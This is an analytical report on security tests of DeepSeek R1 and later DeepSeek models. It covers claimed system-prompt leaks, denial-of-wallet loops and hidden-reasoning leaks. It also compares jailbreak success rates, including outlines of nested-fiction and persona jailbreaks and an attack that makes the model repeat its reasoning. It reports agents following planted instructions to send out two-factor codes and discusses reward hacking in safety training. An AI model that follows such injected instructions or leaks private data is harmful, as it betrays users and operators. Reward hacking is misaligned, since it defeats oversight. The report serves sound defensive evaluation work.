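In early 2025 the security company Wallarm reported that it had jailbroken DeepSeek and extracted its full system prompt. Wallarm's *Jailbreaking Generative AI* prints the text, which is several hundred words of general advice, such as to be honest, adapt to the user's tone and use markdown when helpful. Wallarm kept its method secret and did not name the model version, but wrote that DeepSeek had since fixed the problem.

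There are good reasons to doubt that this was R1's system prompt. DeepSeek said in its usage guidance for R1 that its official website and app used no system prompt, according to a copy on a Chinese forum, *DeepSeek官方刚在X上分享了DeepSeek-R1最佳实践* ("DeepSeek has just shared DeepSeek-R1 best practices on X"). DeepSeek published the official prompt for the updated R1 of May 2025, and NVIDIA reproduces it on its model-hosting site. It has two lines, which name the assistant and its maker and give the date. Another supposed leak, posted on a blog as *DeepSeek-R1 System Prompt*, includes an instruction to comply with Chinese laws and a knowledge cutoff of December 2023, neither of which appears in Wallarm's text.

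Wallarm's text could still be genuine. The company may have tested V3, which DeepSeek's app also offered and which the R1 guidance doesn't cover, or DeepSeek may have changed its setup.

DeepSeek did dismiss a different set of supposed leaks. In April 2025 the CERT Coordination Center, which helps researchers report security flaws to the companies affected, published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*, a note on two attacks that worked on many chatbots. One used a fictional scenario nested inside another, and the other began by asking the model how it should not reply. The note includes a statement from DeepSeek, dated 27 March, that calls the "internal parameters" and "system prompt" in the example it had received "hallucinations of the large model". DeepSeek accepted that the attack was an ordinary jailbreak. Its explanation is plausible, but it had an obvious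 interest in giving it and offered no evidence. It also wasn't responding to Wallarm, whose method may have been different.

The best way to verify a leak is to plant a known secret. A tester puts a long random string in the system prompt, attacks the model, and checks whether the exact string appears in the output. The model has practically no chance of guessing it. Trend Micro's experiment used the API key as the planted secret. Searching the reasoning and the answer separately shows where the leak happens.

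Someone attacking another company's service can't plant known text in its system prompt and check whether it leaks. They can repeat the extraction in new conversations and with different methods, and matching text would make a real leak more likely. But a model can also invent the same text repeatedly, so they would need the operator's confirmation to be certain. HiddenLayer didn't publish the system prompt that AutoRT attacked or the text it extracted, so outsiders can't check the result it reported.

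### Loops and the operator's bill

The reasoning can also cost the operator money. HiddenLayer found several prompts that could send R1 into a loop, including the base64 request, which often did so in both English and Chinese. A user can trigger a loop by accident, and an attacker can trigger one deliberately to slow the service down or as a denial-of-wallet attack.

In its own tests, DeepSeek limited R1's responses to 32,768 tokens. At DeepSeek's January 2025 price, a response of that length costs about seven cents, and 100,000 of them would cost about $7,200. An attacker would therefore need many requests to do serious damage to a large company, though a small one might notice sooner. Longer responses also make ordinary use more expensive. In Ahrend and colleagues' simple requests for personal data, the distilled 70B model averaged 565 tokens per response, compared with 167 for Llama 3.3,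 the model DeepSeek built it from.

Some of the loops may have come from the sampling settings. DeepSeek reported that reasoning models repeat themselves more when the software always picks the most likely next token, and it recommended adding some randomness. HiddenLayer didn't report which settings it used. Whatever the cause, an operator can limit the damage with a maximum response length and a quota for each user.

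### Hiding the reasoning

Trend Micro recommended that chatbot applications remove the text in the think tags before showing a response to users. OpenAI was already obscuring its models' reasoning when R1 came out, and CyberInsider's *Chinese AI Model DeepSeek R1 Is a Privacy and Security Nightmare* noted the contrast when covering tests by the security company KELA. In 2026, Ahrend and colleagues still ran into this restriction when they demanded step-by-step reasoning from OpenAI's o3, which replied 35% of the time that it couldn't share its internal reasoning. Operators of newer DeepSeek models also have to decide whether to hide the reasoning, since the format that DeepSeek documents for its V4 series still includes an extended-thinking mode.

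Removing the reasoning would have kept the API key from Trend Micro's user. It's easy to do and hides most of the text that isn't meant as part of the answer, so an operator should do it by default for a public chatbot. But it doesn't always work, because R1 sometimes reasons outside its reasoning tags. Green and colleagues found reasoning in the answer part of 6.0% of R1's outputs. In one case, R1 correctly refused to give a restaurant the user's age, then started reasoning again after the closing tag and wrote that the user was 41. A filter that only deletes the text between the tags would have left the age visible.

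An attacker can also ask the model for its hidden reasoning, which is still in its context when it writes the answer. Green and colleagues tested this by adding an instruction to repeat anything that began with a typical reasoning phrase, such as "Okay,". They compared this with an attack on the system prompt. Averaged across the models, the attack on the reasoning exposed at least one additional piece of private data 24.7% of the time.

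Even if the reasoning is hidden, the API key is still in the prompt, and a user can try to get the model to put it in its answer with any of the prompt injections that worked on R1. Holmes and Gooderham therefore advise against putting sensitive information in system prompts. The model can draft the request without the key, and ordinary software can add the key before sending it, which protects the key whether or not the reasoning is visible.

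User data is harder to keep out of the reasoning, since an assistant often needs it to do its job. Green and colleagues replaced private details in the reasoning with placeholders before the model wrote its answer. On average, this made answers 3 points more private and 8 points less useful. For R1, privacy didn't change and usefulness rose by 5 points, apparently because R1 relied on the details in the original prompt. Das, Chintha and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts*, instead tried to teach models to leave personal data out of their reasoning. Detailed instructions worked best for the stronger models, while weaker ones needed further training on examples.

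Das and colleagues also point out that hidden reasoning often remains in logs, developer dashboards and analytics systems. An operator that hides traces from users but stores them indefinitely accumulates private data that an intruder or a curious employee could find.

Deleting every trace would solve that problem but make the model harder to oversee. Zhou and colleagues observed that R1's refusals usually depend on whether it identifies a request as unsafe in its reasoning. When R1 complies with an unsafe request, a reviewer can therefore check whether the trace identifies the danger. Traces are useful evidence, though incomplete, since they don't always include what drove the answer. Outside researchers would also lose access to the traces. Green and colleagues tested only open models, partly because many closed ones don't provide their raw reasoning. Users would lose a way to spot where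 an answer went wrong.

For most operators, the sensible compromise is to hide the reasoning from the public, let a few reviewers read it, and delete it after a short period. These measures don't keep harmful content from someone running R1's weights on their own machine, who can always read the full trace.

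## How the report compares with other tests of R1

HiddenLayer wrote that R1 was less secure than other modern models, but it reported no attacks on any other model and no success rates. Other groups measured success rates, and most of them ran the same tests on rival models.

Security companies were the quickest to publish tests of R1. On 31 January 2025, the day after HiddenLayer's report, Cisco published a jailbreak test run with the University of Pennsylvania. Enkrypt AI's *Red Teaming Report* (2025) covered five kinds of bad output. Bachwani's *DeepSeek Failed Over Half of the Jailbreak Tests by Qualys TotalAI* (2025) gave results from Qualys. All three companies sell security products for AI systems, as HiddenLayer does, and each recommended the kind of protection it sells.

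Groups with other interests tested R1 later. Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues tested it for FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, in *Illusory Safety* (2025). DeepSeek published its own jailbreak test months later in the long version of *DeepSeek-R1*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran another, which its parent agency, NIST, summarized in September 2025 in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

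| Test | Model tested | Attack | Trials | Result | Comparison models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | R1 | Automated search for a jailbreak | 50 HarmBench requests | 100% | Llama 3.1 405B 96%, o1-preview 26%, three others |
| Enkrypt AI | R1 | Prompts for five kinds of bad output | Not given | Bias 83%, insecure code 78%, harmful content 45%, chemical, biological and cyber content 13%, toxicity 6.68% | GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3 Opus |
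| Bachwani (Qualys) | Distilled Llama 8B | 18 types of jailbreak; questions in 16 categories | 885; 891 | 58%; 61% | None |
| Murphy and colleagues (FAR.AI) | R1 | About a dozen jailbreaks | Requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark | "Somewhat less robust" than rivals | GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | R1 without its outside filter | 2,232 jailbreak templates, paired at random with questions | Drawn from 1,120 questions | 85.9% | V3 36.4%, GPT-4o 30.4%, Qwen2.5 72B 29.7%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 26.2%, o1 12.1% |
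| NIST (CAISI) | R1-0528, the May 2025 update | A common jailbreak | Not in the announcement | 94% | US models 8% |

### Why the rates can't be ranked

Cisco and Qualys counted successful attacks differently, so their success rates of 100% against R1 and 58% against the 8B distilled model don't show that the distilled model is safer. Cisco counted a request as a success if its algorithm found any jailbreak for it. Qualys counted each of its 885 attacks separately. If an attack has a 20% chance of working each time, a tester who counts every attempt will report about 20%, while a tester who makes ten independent attempts at each request and counts it as a success if any of them works will report about 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

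The testers also defined failure differently. Some of Qualys's categories, such as factual inconsistencies and legal information, have little to do with security. On HarmBench, reciting song lyrics can count the same as helping someone commit a poisoning. Automated judges also make errors. Murphy and colleagues found that automatic rewriting sometimes made a harmful request nearly harmless, but their judge still gave the response a high harm score.

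It is therefore only worth comparing models within one test, and even there the details matter.

### What 50 requests can show

Cisco drew its 50 harmful requests at random from the 400 in HarmBench and used an algorithm to search for a jailbreak for each one. The algorithm succeeded on all 50 with R1. Fortune (2025) incorrectly described the requests as 50 common jailbreak prompts. SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* lists the other models as Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

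In Cisco's test, the algorithm jailbroke R1 on all 50 requests (100%), Llama on 48 (96%) and o1-preview on 13 (26%). If R1 and Llama were equally easy to jailbreak and the algorithm failed twice in total, both failures would be on Llama a quarter of the time. The test is therefore almost no evidence that R1 was weaker than Llama. The gap of 37 requests between R1 and o1-preview is far too large to be luck.

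In a test that cost less than $50, the algorithm succeeded on all 50 requests. This is a strong result, but it doesn't prove that R1 always fails. If the algorithm's true success rate is *p*, the chance of 50 successes in a row is *p*⁵⁰, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.94. The true rate is therefore above about 94% with 95% confidence (one-sided).

Cisco's result holds for one algorithm and one setting. Cisco ran the models at temperature 0, which makes the test easier to reproduce, but DeepSeek recommends running R1 with some randomness.

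### "11 times more likely"

Enkrypt AI's *DeepSeek Safety Report* (2025), the web version of its findings, highlights the claim that R1 was 11 times more likely than o1 to create harmful output. R1's rate was 45%, so o1's must have been about 4%. That is a big difference, but the multiple is very sensitive to small changes in o1's low rate. R1 would have been 7.5 times as likely if o1's rate had been 6%, and 15 times as likely if it had been 3%. Enkrypt AI didn't publish the number of trials, so readers can't calculate the uncertainty.

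Reporting results as multiples also makes them hard to compare with each other. Enkrypt AI reported that R1 was 4.5 times as likely as GPT-4o to produce toxic text, but only 1.25 times as likely to produce insecure code. The implied rates for GPT-4o are about 1.5% for toxicity and 62% for insecure code. R1's rate was therefore about 5 percentage points higher for toxicity and 16 points higher for insecure code, despite the smaller multiple for insecure code.

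Bias had the highest rate, at 83%. The summary compares R1 only with Claude 3 Opus, which was a third as biased. In the body of the report, Enkrypt AI wrote that R1 was about as biased as GPT-4o and o1. The result therefore wouldn't help a company choose between R1 and OpenAI's models, even though Enkrypt AI rated R1's bias "HIGH". Enkrypt AI gave the same rating to toxicity, which had a rate of 6.68%.

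Some of Enkrypt AI's published samples are mild. The example of harmful content is a blog post on terrorist recruitment, which R1 presented as a guide to countering it. The example of insecure code is a short program that stays in memory under DOS, an operating system from the 1980s, and does nothing malicious. The chemical example explains how mustard gas damages DNA, which is textbook toxicology and doesn't help anyone make the gas. Enkrypt AI may have withheld its worst examples, as a responsible tester might, but the published ones don't show that 45% or 78% of the outputs were dangerous.

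The report is also little help with HiddenLayer's warnings about leaks. Enkrypt AI's web page marks data privacy as "Not Tested".

### A small model with R1's name

Qualys tested the distilled 8B model, although it described its work as an analysis of "DeepSeek's flagship reasoning model". According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek built the 8B model from Llama-3.1-8B, the version that Meta had not yet tuned to act as an assistant, and fine-tuned it on the 800,000 examples from R1's own training. The 8B model therefore had neither Meta's safety tuning nor the reinforcement learning that rewarded R1 for safe answers.

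Qualys's 58% failure rate comes from 885 attacks, so its sampling error is only about three points either way if the attacks were independent. But Qualys tested DeepSeek's version of Llama 3.1 8B, not R1 itself. Many of Qualys's 18 jailbreak types use personas, as DAN and EvilBot do, so the result still broadly supports HiddenLayer's finding. Qualys tested no comparison model, however. The obvious choice was Meta's own assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B, which would have shown whether a company takes on extra risk by choosing DeepSeek's version.

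### DeepSeek's safety training and its filter

DeepSeek says it trained R1 for safety using a *reward model*, a second model that scored R1's whole response, including the reasoning, during reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained the reward model on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled "safe" or "unsafe".

DeepSeek trained R1 on safety scores only briefly. The last stage of reinforcement learning had 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used the safety and helpfulness scores only in the final 400. If this stage kept the earlier one's batch size of 32 questions per step, as DeepSeek's description implies, those 400 steps covered 12,800 questions, including mathematics and code as well as general requests. Even if all of them had been general requests, drawn in proportion from DeepSeek's 66,000 helpfulness questions and 12,000 harmlessness questions, only about 2,000 would have concerned safety.

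DeepSeek's own service has another layer of protection, the *risk control system*. After each round, software checks the user's message against a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the exchange to DeepSeek-V3 with a prompt that lists eleven safety standards, and V3 checks whether the response breaks any of them. The service can then retract the response. People who download R1 don't get this system, but DeepSeek published the prompt and recommends that developers build something similar. Developers would need to edit the prompt first, since one of the standards requires compliance with local laws and policies.

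DeepSeek tested R1 with and without the filter. It wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of risk and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120 questions. It asked R1 these questions directly, then combined them with jailbreak templates. GPT-4o classified each response as safe, unsafe or a refusal.

Without the filter, R1's unsafe response rate rose from 25.2% to 85.9% when DeepSeek added the jailbreaks. With the filter, the rate fell from 8.5% to 4.3%, apparently because the jailbreaks made the requests easier to catch. The filtered system refused 87.3% of the jailbreak prompts and 27.3% of the direct questions. R1 alone refused 5.6% of the direct questions, so the filtered system is more likely to refuse users who ask about sensitive subjects for good reasons.

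The 85.9% is the most convincing number in the table, because DeepSeek had an interest in reporting a lower one. Its written conclusions are much milder, describing R1's safety as moderate and comparable to GPT-4o's. That is fair for direct questions, where GPT-4o gave unsafe responses 22.0% of the time, but with jailbreaks R1's rate was nearly three times GPT-4o's. DeepSeek attributes the greater weakness of open models to the missing filter, but V3 also had no filter in this comparison, and its rate with jailbreaks was 36.4%.

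### Did cheap training make R1 easier to jailbreak?

Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's low-cost methods, including reinforcement learning, self-evaluation through chain of thought, and distillation, "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". It gave no experimental evidence for this, and several readers objected in the article's comments.

DeepSeek's numbers provide a partial test. V3 and R1 share a base model, so they share any savings DeepSeek made in pre-training. V3's rate under jailbreaks was only 6 points above GPT-4o's, but R1's was 50 points above V3's. Low-cost pre-training therefore can't explain the gap between V3 and R1, which must come from what DeepSeek did afterward. DeepSeek estimates that this later work cost about $294,000.

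Distillation is an unlikely cause of R1's weak defenses, since DeepSeek used it to make smaller models from R1. Reasoning doesn't necessarily weaken a model's defenses either. OpenAI's o1, also a reasoning model, had the lowest unsafe rate of the models tested without DeepSeek's filter, at 12.1%, although OpenAI's own filters may have lowered that rate.

The short safety phase is a better explanation. DeepSeek wrote that it limited training on these scores because more steps could lead to *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to get high scores without giving better answers, and it documented this problem with the helpfulness scores. Cost doesn't seem to have been the reason the phase was short. If the reason was reward hacking, DeepSeek lacked a reliable way to score safety, and more computing power alone would not have fixed that.

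Alternatively, R1's training may have made it better at following complicated instructions, including the ones in a jailbreak. DeepSeek's test can't distinguish between these explanations. To do that, someone would have to train R1 for longer on safety and repeat the test. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports that Huawei and Zhejiang University have produced a version called DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats. If Huawei is right, better training could have prevented much of the weakness.

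### Was R1 less secure than its rivals?

DeepSeek's test is good evidence that R1 without a filter was easier to jailbreak than other models of its time. V3 and Qwen2.5, which are open models that DeepSeek could test without a filter, both did far better than R1. The comparison with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models is somewhat unfair to R1, because their scores reflect any filters those companies use.

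Murphy and colleagues at FAR.AI found a smaller difference, using a score that reflects how specific and convincing a harmful response is as well as whether the model refuses. R1 seemed "somewhat less robust" overall, but the differences between models varied widely by jailbreak. R1 stood out most on non-violent crimes such as fraud and cybercrime.

R1's rivals were also vulnerable to jailbreaks. In April 2025, CERT/CC reported that one jailbreak worked on services from eight companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, DeepSeek, Google, xAI, Meta and Mistral. A second worked on all of these except Meta's. The attacks needed almost no rewording between services. CERT/CC gave no success rates, so we can't tell from its note which service was weakest. But since the same attacks worked on R1's rivals, a single screenshot of a jailbroken R1 isn't evidence that R1 is less secure than they are.

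CAISI's results look much worse for DeepSeek. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4). The gap is partly because the OpenAI models came out months after R1-0528. Ticong reports that CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from their downloaded weights, so the tests did not include the risk control system. The announcement also has an obvious political purpose, with the commerce secretary declaring in it that "American AI dominates". Its framing therefore calls for caution, though the direction of the result agrees with DeepSeek's own.

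CAISI also measured prompt injection, which HiddenLayer had demonstrated on R1 without giving a rate. CAISI ran models as agents in a simulated environment that contained planted malicious instructions. According to Ticong, R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the US models. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow the planted instructions than those built on leading US models.

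HiddenLayer's claim was therefore right about the downloaded weights, though HiddenLayer hadn't done the measurements to support it. For DeepSeek's own service, the evidence is against the claim. In DeepSeek's jailbreak test, R1 with the filter on had a rate of 4.3%, lower than any other company's model. That evidence comes only from DeepSeek, and it covers harmful content, not the privacy problems of sending data to DeepSeek.

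The comparison matters less to someone who wants to misuse a model. Murphy and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the distilled 70B version of R1 to remove their safeguards. Before the fine-tuning, the models refused almost every harmful request that came without a jailbreak. Afterward, all of them scored over 80% for harmfulness. A company can add filters to a fine-tuning service it controls, but it can't filter the fine-tuning of weights that people have already downloaded.

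### Newer models and longer conversations

DeepSeek's later models refuse more but are still easy to jailbreak. For FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro with requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every direct request, but three attacks that needed little skill succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

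One of the three was a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model, V3.2, and it worked without changes. HiddenLayer had found the same kind of neglect when it tested R1 with DAN. Struppek and colleagues sent all their requests through DeepSeek's official developer interface, so either the risk control system didn't cover that interface or the attacks got past it. The stakes are also higher than with R1. CAISI (2026) estimated that V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5.

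Other open models have done better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese open-weight model refused most malicious requests about hacking, even with a public jailbreak, and that no public hijacking attack worked on it. But it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models did. CAISI also warned that people who run the model themselves can still get around its safeguards.

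Cisco has since become more cautious about the kind of number it published for R1. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 closed models for the company, using single prompts and conversations in which the attacker adapted to the model's replies. Attack success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% for conversations, and the models ranked differently in the two tests. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 18.10% for single prompts and 73.35% for conversations, while the rate for Amazon's Nova Lite was about 35 points lower in conversations. Turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast lowered its rate in conversations by about 45 points, which is further evidence that reasoning doesn't in itself make a model less safe.

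Conley and Chang concluded that single-prompt rates alone may not be enough to base security decisions on, and they listed HarmBench among the benchmarks with this limitation. They had tested each model with 2,006 single prompts, while Cisco had used 50 to reach its verdict on R1.
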